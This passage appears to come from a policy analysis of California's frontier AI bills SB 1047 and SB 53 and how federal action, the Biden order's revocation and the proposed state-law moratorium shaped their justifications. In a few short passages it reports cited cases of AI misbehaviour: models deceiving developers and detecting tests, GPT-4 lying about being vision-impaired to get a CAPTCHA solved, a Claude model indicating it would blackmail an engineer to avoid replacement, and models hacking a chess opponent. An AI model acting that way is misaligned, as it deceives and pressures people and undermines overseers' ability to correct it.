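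SB 1047 overlapped far more with what companies had promised to do voluntarily. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the bill on this ground in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), writing that the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Opponents saw the same similarity as a sign that the bill was unnecessary.

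The two sides disagreed about how far voluntary commitments could be relied on. A company that has promised to test its models can stop when testing becomes expensive or a competitor is about to release first. A law removes that choice, even if the company already runs every required test. The bill would have repeated the content of the voluntary commitments and made it enforceable, so calling the bill duplication assumes that companies would have kept their word anyway.

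Government expertise is a better example of duplication. The April version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Department of Technology to issue its own guidance, standards and best practices, while NIST was working on guidance for the same class of models. OpenAI's warning about competition for scarce specialists applies to this arrangement, as does the remark by SIIA and CTA that relying on the federal institute would spare California's budget. The vetoed bill relied instead on a Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency, so state officials would still have needed some of that expertise. Duplication was therefore a fair criticism of how California planned to administer the law, but it did not show that developers already had equivalent duties.

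California's legislators had also considered how the bill would fit with other laws. Its duties would have applied in addition to any imposed elsewhere, so a developer could not have avoided them by complying with a federal requirement. If Commerce had completed its reporting rule, a clause accepting federal reports in place of state ones would have removed most of the repeated paperwork. SB 53 has such a clause for incident reports.

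### Wiener's replies and the use of federal guidance

Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that Congress had passed no major technology law in decades apart from the TikTok ban. California had already legislated on data privacy, social media and net neutrality where Congress had not. He also cited the Biden order in support of his bill because it addressed the same kinds of risk. Lofgren had called those risks hypothetical, and Wiener could answer that a president from her own party took them seriously.

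Wiener conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance, but it had published a detailed draft in July, and the largest developers had committed at a summit in Seoul to test their models. He argued that a bill that referred to outside standards could keep up as those standards improved, and that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill, went further in *Setting the Record Straight*, which called it false that developers would have to follow guidance that did not exist. It said that the bill did not make NIST's guidance mandatory and that NIST had released guidance in July. The first point is right about the vetoed text, which only required developers to consider federal guidance. Lofgren's description fits the April version much better, because that version would have required developers to implement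 all "covered guidance", including NIST's. The second point is only half right, because the July document was a draft. Lofgren had good reason to call the science immature, but by the end of August the bill depended on it less than she had feared.

These references to guidance are further evidence against the duplication claim. Federal scientists would have written voluntary guidance, and California would have required developers to consider it. The arrangement had a weakness that opponents did not raise, because California could not control what the federal institute published. If a new administration had changed the institute's priorities, as Trump's did in 2025, the guidance developers had to consider would have changed too.

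Wiener replied to OpenAI that Congress would ideally deal with the subject but had not done so, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He also complained that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, in a press release copied in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). That complaint is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving the Attorney General and a new state board responsibility for the safety protocols, though it said little about what the protocols should contain.

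After the veto, Wiener said that developers of extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Michigan Public, 2024). The Biden order was still in force, but his wording was accurate because the order required developers to report and did not restrict what they could build or release. He also blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis". He was in effect making the vacuum argument almost four months before Trump revoked the order.

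### Newsom's veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), issued on 29 September, Newsom presented the central issue as whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on the risks it actually poses. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model. A large system would have faced strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

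Newsom could have made these objections even if the federal government had done nothing about AI. His stated reason most closely resembles a different industry argument, which the California Chamber's coalition had been making since the spring. The coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, and it repeated this to legislators in August.

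In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi disputed the governor's description of the bill, arguing that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That describes the safety protocol well, but the bill went further by banning the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Newsom then rejected the claim OpenAI had made five weeks earlier, and said California did have a role in regulating AI's implications for national security. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress", as long as it was based on evidence and science. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

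Newsom referred to Congress, and an executive order is an act of the president, so Biden's order was never the federal action Newsom had in mind. By Newsom's reasoning, Trump's revocation of the order did not change the case for a separate California law.

Newsom mentioned the AI Safety Institute in only one sentence of the message, where he wrote that it was developing evidence-based guidance on national security risks. In the next sentence he cited risk analyses by California agencies, which he had commissioned through a state executive order in September 2023. He gave both as examples of expert work that could inform policymakers. Since he included the state's own analyses, he probably meant that California should wait for better evidence, whichever government produced it, rather than that federal work made state action unnecessary.

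Newsom's position was therefore closer to Lofgren's than to the U.S. Chamber's. He never mentioned the Biden order or its reporting duty, and he did not write that SB 1047 duplicated federal work. That work was at most a secondary reason for his veto, and he used it to support a complaint about timing and evidence.

A governor may have reasons that he leaves out of a veto message. Members of Congress from his own party and much of the state's most valuable industry had asked him to reject the bill. His main stated reason also seems inconsistent with his later support for SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Perhaps the threshold troubled him less when lighter duties depended on it. But his later conduct is no reason to read a hidden argument about duplication into the message.

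### Reliance on an order that a president could revoke

California needed some assurance that federal work on frontier AI would continue before it could leave the issue to the federal government. OpenAI and the trade associations offered none. OpenAI repeatedly cited the Biden order as a sign of progress without mentioning that the next president could revoke it. The California Chamber relied on guidance written because the order required it. They wrote these letters less than three months before a presidential election, after the Republican Party had publicly promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order.

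Wiener's reply to Lofgren did not raise the possibility that a new president would revoke the order either, although it would have helped his case. A state law does not lapse when a new president takes office, and he could have accepted everything his opponents said about federal activity and still asked what would happen to it in January 2025. He argued instead from the record of Congress and the weakness of voluntary promises, and both arguments were sound in 2024 whoever won the election.

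The revocation weakened the opponents' case less than this oversight might suggest, because they had relied mostly on voluntary work, much of which survived the change of president. The compulsory reporting duty ended, but they had overlooked it anyway. Their version of the duplication claim was already flawed in August 2024 for a different reason, which is that voluntary cooperation with a federal institute does not duplicate a legal duty.

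Lofgren and Eshoo's argument was less vulnerable to a change of president, because they asked California to defer to federal legislation, which only Congress can repeal. But Congress had not passed such legislation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported that Congress and the White House had spent nearly two years trying to decide on an approach. On 11 September, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, nine bills, most of them on AI, were still before the House science committee. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills* (2024) lists measures on small businesses, education and the workforce among them.

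Lofgren was nevertheless optimistic after the veto, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance." Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, pressed the bill's congressional opponents to act on that. According to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, it asked them to pursue in Washington the parts of SB 1047 they had praised, beginning with whistleblower protection.

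OpenAI came closest to recognising how fragile the federal arrangements were. It told Wiener that it had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have given the AI Safety Institute congressional backing. Without that backing, the Commerce Department could close the institute at will, but OpenAI presented the bill as another sign that federal policy was advancing.

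## What the working group report says about federal policy

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to help California find workable rules for frontier AI. They began while Biden's order was in force, published a draft two months after Trump revoked it, and finished in June 2025. If the revocation changed expert opinion in California about the need for a state law, their report should contain some sign of it, but the final text mentions the revocation only in the word "since-rescinded".

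### The group's task and timetable

The three co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (Li, Cuéllar and Chayes) set out their plan in *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, dated 11 December 2024. Newsom had asked them to help assess what generative AI could do and how it might develop, with a focus on frontier models. They planned to review the research, release a draft report in the first quarter of 2025, collect comments, and deliver a final version to the governor and the Legislature by the summer. They met both deadlines. The update does not mention federal policy, although Trump's election victory five weeks earlier had made the repeal of Biden's order likely.

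Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the report's lead writers. Five senior advisers and 13 other researchers helped them, all in a personal capacity. Outside reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, and Janet Napolitano, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security. The group then received more than 60 public comments. Academics, businesses and non-profit organisations each sent at least a quarter of them.

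In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offer principles that state officials could use when writing laws, without arguing for or against any particular bill. This gave them a reason to stay out of party politics, so their near silence about Trump's decisions does not prove that they thought the decisions unimportant. But a claim that the revocation shaped their advice needs evidence from the advice itself or from what they said elsewhere.

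### Where federal policy appears

The working group report calls Biden's order "since-rescinded" in a survey of AI policy around the world. It mentions the order in the same sentence as the European Union's AI Act, then lists work by the G7, the United Nations, Brazil, China and others. It does not explain what the order had required or what its loss meant. The report refers to the order once more in a discussion of thresholds, using its figure of 10^26 operations as one example, without repeating that Trump had revoked it.

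Bommasani and colleagues never mention the duty to report to the Commerce Department, so they do not use its loss as an argument for state action. Their chapter on transparency lists existing policies that ask or require developers to disclose information. The list includes a California law on training data, the EU's AI Act, voluntary commitments that the Biden administration and the G7 obtained from companies, and further commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. The lost federal duty would have fitted there as an example of something California might want to replace. They may have left it out because the federal reports were confidential and they were mainly interested in public disclosure.

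One section of the final text deals specifically with what had changed since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By the time it appeared, Trump had revoked the Biden order, Lutnick had renamed the AI Safety Institute, and the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI regulation (the moratorium). The section includes none of these events. It is entirely about technology:

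- Developers had made models better at multi-step reasoning by giving them more computing power while they answered, as well as during training.
- AI agents could now carry out tasks such as booking reservations with little supervision.
- There was more evidence that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
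- Researchers had found more signs of models deceiving their developers, and models could often detect that someone was testing them.

Bommasani and colleagues treated the risks as having become easier to document in the months after the veto, which is a reason to reconsider regulation regardless of who is president.

They also expected federal agencies to remain useful, and their advice suggests they did not think federal work on AI had collapsed. They suggest that states could use the technical infrastructure and expertise of federal AI institutions for standardised risk evaluations, and that testing by the American and British AI institutes might help establish which evaluations are trustworthy enough for a law to rely on. Their models for incident reporting are the federal systems for cyberattacks, aviation accidents and reactions to vaccines. They also build on a recommendation that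 some of them had helped to write, issued by the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal panel.

The advice has the same weakness as SB 1047's references to federal guidance. When the institute stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, states lost much of what the working group had hoped they could use. The report does not discuss the possibility that publication would stop.

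### The argument for state action

The working group report's case for regulation begins with a lack of information. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and they disclose little of it. The report relies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a research project that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on what they made public. The average score was 47 per cent for information about risks, 31 per cent for what companies did to reduce them, and 15 per cent for how people used the models and with what effects. Bommasani, the report's lead writer, had helped to create the index, so the group was partly relying on his work, but few people in the field would dispute that developers disclosed little.

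These scores describe the industry while the Biden order was in force. Confidential reports to the Commerce Department would not have raised them, since the index measures what the public can see. The authors could have made the same argument if Trump had kept the order. They accept that some information should go only to a government agency or an approved auditor, and a federal reporting duty would have suited that purpose. California could reasonably regard the end of that duty as a loss, but the authors set out to solve a different problem.

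The working group report uses two historical cases to explain why voluntary disclosure may fail. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm from smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 per cent, but the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both cases the people who understood the danger best had a financial reason to play it down. The report adds that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Some commenters still objected to the comparison, because AI developers already publish safety frameworks and test results that tobacco companies would never have released.

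A third case, the early internet, supports the claim that governments should act early. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, and its security flaws became harder to fix as it spread. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected computers within a day. The flaws remained long after his conviction. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early choices about both technology and regulation are hard to reverse, and that the opportunity to make good ones may not last.

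This argument was already in the March draft. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance*, an article from a firm that tracks state legislation, quotes the draft's warning that inaction would have very serious consequences if "those who speculate about the most extreme risks" were right. The June version refers instead to "those whose analysis points to" such risks, which makes these people sound much more credible. The new technical evidence is enough to explain the change.

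The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would publish how they manage safety and security. Outside researchers would have legal protection when they tested models, because some developers' terms of service let them ban people who expose flaws. Employees could report dangers without retaliation. After a model's release, developers would have to report serious incidents to the government, and users could do so voluntarily. Disclosure is the basis of this system, but the report considers it insufficient because a company can describe its own practices inaccurately and may not know everything its model can do.

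Lofgren objected in 2024 that the science of AI safety was too immature to support SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues largely share her opinion of the science, calling current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc". But they see this as a reason to require disclosure and incident reports, which would produce the missing evidence. This answers part of her objection well, because a company can describe the tests it ran without certifying that they prove its model safe, whereas SB 1047 would have banned the release of some models on the basis of the same immature tests.

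The working group gives three reasons for a state to regulate AI. Many leading AI companies are in California, states can try out new policies, and every state has a "fundamental obligation" to keep its citizens safe. The group warns against assuming that a lack of specific legislation means a lack of oversight, and it does not claim that the federal government has given up. Morris was convicted under a general federal law on computer crime, and courts and regulators with broad powers tend to step in when legislatures do nothing. But lawsuits come after the damage and deal with one case at a time, so the group would prefer clear rules written with expert advice, "including at the state level".

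The working group report says that California's decisions "will not occur in a vacuum", meaning that other governments are also setting standards. It names US states, the EU, the United Kingdom and China, but not the US government. This omission is the closest the report comes to arguing that there is a federal policy vacuum, and it is weak evidence for that reading because the list ends with "among others".

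### Duplication and "pathways for federal action"

Bommasani and colleagues treat overlap as a problem to solve when drafting a law, whereas the duplication objection had treated existing federal work as a reason for California to hold back. They write that any new transparency policy in California should take account of rules elsewhere and harmonise with them "where appropriate", so that companies do not have to do the same work twice. They expect the extra cost to be low because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. They also recommend combining incident reports where several systems exist, since people who have to report the same thing repeatedly may stop reporting.

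By this reasoning, if the Commerce Department had completed its quarterly reporting rule, California could have accepted the same forms and definitions and asked separately for what the public needed to know. The report cites pesticides as an example of an industry that two governments regulate. The federal Environmental Protection Agency evaluates the safety of pesticides, while California's agencies also assess them, fine people who misuse them and support farmers who adopt safer methods.

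The report acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because California can control which pesticides farmers use within its borders, but software and its effects cross them easily. A state AI law therefore affects people elsewhere far more than a state pesticide law does, which was part of the reason Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to Congress. The report does not respond to that argument directly. It expresses hope that California can offer other states a "blueprint", but this does not settle whether one state should set policy for the country.

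The working group report's most important statement on federal power is that well-designed state laws can keep open "critical pathways for federal action that provide a comparable degree of protection to consumers". California would make room for a federal rule that protected people about as well as its own. A federal law that stopped states from regulating without setting rules of its own would clearly fail this condition. The report does not say who should decide whether state and federal protections are comparable, or by what test.

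By June 2025 there was little federal regulation for California to harmonise with. The commenters who worried about fragmentation mentioned other states, the EU's AI Act and international standards. In this respect the revocation made the report's position easier to defend, because it had removed the only compulsory American reporting system that a state transparency law would have overlapped with, though the report does not make this argument.

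Industry was already fairly comfortable with the draft on this point. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, quoted a representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, who praised the draft for surveying existing laws and said this would help prevent duplicate regulation. It also quoted Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, who thought the draft was too timid and warned that other states would set the terms of AI governance if California did nothing. His argument, made two months after the revocation, rested on competition between states rather than on the absence of federal rules.

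### What changed between March and June

The final version lists the main changes since the draft, several of which concern federal policy. Bommasani and colleagues write that they made the discussion of state policy and its relationship with other jurisdictions, "especially the federal government", more rigorous. They added "state-federal dynamics" to several historical cases. In the chapter on transparency, they added references to harmonising regulation and to existing technical expertise that states could use.

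The report's introduction mentions pathways for federal action, and its chapter on transparency suggests that states use federal institutions for evaluations. The tobacco case includes a pointed remark that states tried to respond firmly to the harm from smoking but "were preempted by weaker federal regulation", meaning that federal law displaced state law. The report does not describe how this happened. Its only example of a state proposal is a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on cigarette packets, which the companies opposed. This history is thin, but it is plainly relevant to the spring of 2025.

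Several commenters discussed California's importance to American AI and urged the state to avoid overregulation. The report notes that these comments arrived "prior to recent developments at the federal level". Those developments cannot include Trump's revocation of the Biden order, because every comment on the draft came at least eight weeks after the revocation. The working group published the draft on 18 March, and according to CalMatters the public had until 8 April to respond. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) gives 8 April as its submission date.

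In *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, an article for The Verge, Field (2025) quotes Singer as saying that policy conversations had "completely shifted on the federal level" since the draft. He also argued that California could lead a "harmonization effort" among states. This answers the claim that state laws would conflict with one another, which supporters of the moratorium were making in June and opponents of SB 1047 had made the previous August.

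The renaming of the AI Safety Institute was late enough to count as a recent development, but it does not explain the changes well. Lutnick announced it only two weeks before the final version appeared, and that version still uses the old name. It does use the name the British institute adopted in February 2025, so that part of the text was kept up to date until at least then. The added passages are also about who may regulate, which the new name did not affect.

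The moratorium fits much better than the revocation. It became a serious prospect in May, after the comments had closed, and it would have prevented states from doing what the authors recommended. The new remark about tobacco describes the danger of federal law displacing stronger state law. It doesn't apply to the revocation, which removed a federal requirement and left states as free to legislate as before. The reference to "comparable" protection also makes most sense as a reply to people who wanted to displace state laws without replacing them.

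The link between the revisions and the moratorium is an inference, because Bommasani and colleagues do not name the moratorium. They attribute their revisions to further review, the comments and the rapid pace of change in frontier AI. Other federal decisions that spring may also have contributed. But the timing rules out the revocation as one of the "recent developments", and the content of the changes suggests that preemption was one.

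The revocation could also have influenced the draft, because it happened while the group was writing it. If the Biden order had survived and Commerce had completed its rule, the group would have had to explain how its proposals fitted with that rule. It might have recommended that California rely on federal reports for sensitive information and require only public disclosure. This is plausible, but no published document supports it. The co-leads' December update described a plan of work without any conclusions, so there is no earlier position to compare with the draft.

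The working group report does not give the revocation as a reason for California to act, though it easily could have. State Senator Tom Umberg made that argument in *Now that Trump has undone the AI Executive Order, California must lead*, an opinion article the Sacramento Bee published soon after Trump revoked the order.

### How Newsom presented the report

The governor's staff announced the two versions of the report very differently. The press release of 18 March, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (California Governor's Office, 2025), is about the state's economic success. In it, Newsom says that "the future happens in California first" and that the state has a responsibility to guide the industry safely while maintaining its "economic dominance". The release does not mention Trump or a gap in federal oversight. Newsom had already allowed in passing, in his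 veto message, that a California-only approach might be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. If he thought in March that the revocation had strengthened the case for a state law, the release would have been a natural place to say so.

The California Governor's Office put Trump in the headline of its 17 June release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), which presents the report's final version as California's response to the president's budget bill and its moratorium. Newsom accuses Trump of "dismantling laws protecting public safety", referring to California's bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfake pornography and scam robocalls. None of these laws regulates the development of frontier models, and this release does not mention the Biden order either.

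The June release therefore gives the report a political purpose that its authors had avoided stating. They had written about preemption in general terms and had not mentioned Trump, whereas the governor used their work in a dispute over whether states could keep their own AI laws. The release is good evidence of what concerned Newsom's office that month, but weaker evidence of what the authors thought.

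Some commentators went further than either the working group or the governor. The law firm Fisher Phillips told its business readers in *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* that California was stepping into a "Leadership Void", while noting that Congress was debating a ban on state AI laws. The phrase is the law firm's own, though it comes close to the vacuum argument. The working group had asked California to leave room for federal action, and the governor was complaining that Washington was about to do too much.

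## The reasons given for SB 53 in 2025

Supporters of SB 53 could point to three failings in Washington: Trump had revoked the Biden order, Congress had passed no broad AI statute, and from May 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. Congress's inaction was already several years old, and the attempted ban was separate from the revocation. The revocation therefore helped the case for SB 53 only to the extent that people argued from the revoked order itself, and very few did.

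### Umberg's argument from the revocation

State Senator Thomas Umberg made the argument directly in a January article for the Sacramento Bee, which Government Technology reprinted as *With AI Executive Order Rescinded, California Must Lead on AI Regulation*. He described the Biden order as an attempt to reduce the risks of AI to consumers, workers and national security. He wrote that, with the order gone and Congress divided, little could be expected of Washington and California had to "step up". "Divided" is loose, since Republicans narrowly controlled both houses at the time, but he was right that Congress would pass no broad AI statute that year.

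Umberg needed both parts of this argument because Congress could have replaced the order with a statute. He did not mention the duty to report to the Commerce Department. He wrote that his colleagues generally agreed that new AI bills should fit with the European Union's rules.

His proposals also differed greatly from SB 53. He wanted the state to deal with misinformation first and to agree on standard definitions of terms such as "artificial intelligence". He thought California should stop using technical measures such as floating-point operations to decide what to regulate, and should target harm in particular uses instead. He promised "targeted, case-specific regulations rather than sweeping measures". The clearest argument based on the revocation therefore supported a policy much like the one Newsom had described when he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53, by contrast, applies to developers according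 to how much computation they use.

Umberg nevertheless supported SB 53. He voted for it on 8 April in the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he chaired, and again on the Senate floor on 28 May. At that stage the bill covered developers who had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing power. He had criticised this kind of technical threshold, but the bill required little of the developers it covered.

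### The whistleblower bill of spring 2025

MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the bill Wiener introduced in February as largely a protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing requirements. The late March version would have barred developers from punishing employees who reported a critical risk and required developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. It also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. It would not have required developers to publish anything about their models or report to the state.

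The strongest criticism of the Trump administration in the bill's legislative history dates from this period. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the April hearing, includes a statement in which Wiener wrote that California's leadership mattered more than ever because the new administration was "shredding the guardrails" that protected Americans from advanced AI. He did not name the guardrails, but the Biden order is the obvious candidate, since no other federal measure dealt so directly with the dangers of the most advanced models. The remark has little to do with the bill he was presenting, because neither a whistleblower law nor a computing cluster would have given California the information that Commerce had stopped collecting.

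The committee also wrote of a "regulatory vacuum" in the industry and noted that, despite many bills around the country, there was still no comprehensive framework for developing AI safely. This was already true when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The committee argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models, so they depend on insiders to tell them what is wrong.

The bill's three sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) argued that light regulation also weakens ordinary whistleblower law. California already protected employees who reported a violation of the law. In an older industry, a serious hazard usually breaks some rule, so reporting it is protected. The sponsors called AI "a nearly unregulated industry", in which dangerous conduct might be legal and an employee who exposed it might have no protection.

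The revocation made this problem slightly worse. Existing California law covered employees who reported breaches of federal regulations. If Commerce had completed its quarterly reporting rule, that law would probably have covered an employee who revealed that a company had misled the government about its safety tests. Neither Wiener nor the sponsors made this argument, which would have tied the revocation to the bill much more closely than the remark about guardrails did.

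SB 53's supporters hardly needed a federal argument in spring 2025. Nobody had sent the Judiciary Committee a timely letter of opposition. The bill passed two Senate committees by 13 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records a floor vote of 37 to 0, with both Republicans and Democrats in favour.

### The moratorium and its defeat

In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained the moratorium. MultiState explains that the measure would have largely blocked states and local governments from enforcing rules specific to AI.

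Before the moratorium was proposed, California's legislators could argue that the state should act because the federal government had not, and their opponents could answer that it soon would. The moratorium would have stopped states from writing their own AI rules without creating federal ones. Supporters of a state law now had to defend California's right to regulate AI as well as explain why it should.

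The moratorium also helped the case for SB 53, because it undermined the advice to wait. In 2024, Lofgren and others had asked California to hold back while federal scientists and Congress worked out national standards. That advice made sense if standards were coming, but a ten-year ban on state rules, with no federal rules to replace them, suggested that much of Congress was content to have neither. Supporters of the moratorium could reply that a patchwork of state laws would do damage in the meantime, but that is a reason for a single national rule, which the budget bill did not provide.

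The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, after a late compromise had collapsed. The margin exaggerates the support for state regulation. Many Republicans had wanted the moratorium, which is why it passed the House and survived until the last hours of the Senate debate. Some of the 99 senators must therefore have been giving up on a troublesome clause rather than endorsing laws like SB 53. MultiState warned at the time that preemption could return whenever Congress attempted its own AI bill.

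By September the moratorium had become the usual example of the conflict between California and Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* gives the failed moratorium and Trump's July plan to remove regulations his administration considered "onerous" as background to the new law. The moratorium was also a better political target for Newsom than the revocation, because it threatened existing California laws that voters could easily understand.

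### Wiener's expanded bill

MultiState reported the Senate vote against the moratorium in the same weekly bulletin as Wiener's decision to greatly expand SB 53. The expanded bill would require developers of the largest models to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The moratorium's defeat removed an obstacle, since a federal ban would have made the expanded bill unenforceable. The content came from the working group, which had published its final report two weeks before the vote. MultiState suggested the report "perhaps gave the green light".

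Wiener did not mention Washington in the statements that MultiState quotes. He wanted more transparency and accountability so that people could trust AI, and he wanted to "accelerate" and "democratize" its development. He ended one social media message with "No liability" to reassure people who had fought SB 1047. When the working group published its draft, he had praised it for confirming that legislators needed to act quickly because of rapid technical progress.

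By 16 July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held its hearing, Wiener's official statement no longer included the remark about guardrails. The new statement begins with the veto and the working group, and quotes the group on the growing evidence of risk from "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". A report by experts Governor Newsom had chosen was a better argument to put to him than an attack on Trump. Wiener probably did not drop the attack to please Newsom, who was attacking Trump himself that summer.

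The Legislature's proposed findings, as they stood in July, have the same basis. They credit the working group with "sound principles", say that developers know far more about their models than the public does, and cite growing evidence of catastrophic risk. They do not mention the Biden order, Trump or Congress's failure to legislate. Like supporters of SB 1047 in 2024, they note that developers had already voluntarily committed to writing safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments.

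In their letter for the July hearing, the Secure AI Project and its allies called advanced AI "mostly unregulated". They wrote that companies were managing the risks themselves and did not have to tell the public how, or report serious incidents. Biden's order had left the same gap, since the reports made under it were confidential.

The committee compared SB 53 with another state's bill, New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature there had recently passed. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The committee then persuaded Wiener to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to disclose the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities and, from 2030, to have independent auditors check their compliance every year. It argued for audits by comparing developers who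 check their own compliance to students who grade their own exams, which no teacher allows.

### The committee's case in September

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 29-page analysis for the hearing of 11 September, is the fullest official case for the bill in nearly its final form. It does not mention the revocation of the Biden order or the moratorium. The only executive order it mentions is Newsom's from September 2023, which appears in a long quotation from his veto message.

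The committee relied on the working group's recommendations and on examples of what AI systems could already do:

- Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training to create a pandemic. Within an hour they had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them.
- Researchers altered a system designed to discover medicines so that it would look for toxic molecules. It generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours.
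- During testing, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites, and told them it was a human with impaired vision.
- Anthropic's researchers let a Claude model learn that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail him.

The first three examples date from 2022 and 2023, so Newsom could have known about them when he vetoed SB 1047. The blackmail test was new in 2025, as was a report that models losing at chess sometimes tried to hack their opponent. The committee described this evidence with some care, writing that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons "at least in theory". In July it had written that the model actually blackmailed the engineer, but it later toned down that account.

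It also cited a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by nearly 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove useless, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared when a model's abilities suddenly improve. This is a reason to start collecting information early, and it would have applied equally under Biden.

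The committee's silence about the revocation is good evidence of how legislators justified the bill, but weaker evidence of what they privately thought. Committee analysts normally explain how a bill would change existing law, which no longer included the Biden order. They also reuse old text. On 12 September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted Wiener's July statement, which still described companies reporting incidents to the Attorney General, although the bill now had them report to Cal OES. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly's floor analysis of the 5 September version, largely condenses the privacy committee's work and does not mention the revocation either.

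In its summary of the 2 September version of SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that operators of computing clusters would have to obtain information about their customers. This requirement would have partly replaced the Biden order's planned rules on foreign cloud customers, but it is not in the July text or the 5 September version. SB 1047 had contained a similar requirement, so an analyst probably copied the sentence from an old summary.

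The September analysis does not mention the Biden order, although it had room to do so. It includes Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, which takes up more space than a sentence on the order would have.

### Anthropic's letter and Newsom's signing message

Anthropic did give a reason that concerned the federal government. In its support letter, which the Assembly privacy committee printed in September, the company wrote that frontier AI was best regulated at the federal level, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". This is a complaint about a lack of consensus in Congress, which Anthropic could have made in any recent year.

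The rest of Anthropic's letter was about competition. Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and it wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. It argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because a law that codifies its existing practice requires little change from it and may require more from a more secretive competitor. The argument is still reasonable, and it resembles what Wiener said in 2024 about voluntary promises.

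*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) gave federal inaction more prominence than the legislative analysts had. Newsom wrote that California's position in the industry gave it a unique opportunity to offer other governments a blueprint, "especially" in the absence of a comprehensive federal policy framework and national safety standards. He had used the same word about Congress's inaction in his veto message. Both times, he treated federal inaction as strengthening a case he had already made on other grounds.

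His wording could include the loss of the Biden order, the nearest thing the country had had to a comprehensive federal AI policy, but he did not name the order. In that day's press release, the Governor of California blamed the federal government's failure to "enact" a sensible policy, a verb that suits a statute better than an executive order. The release also includes statements by Wiener and the three leaders of the working group, none of whom mentions a federal failure.

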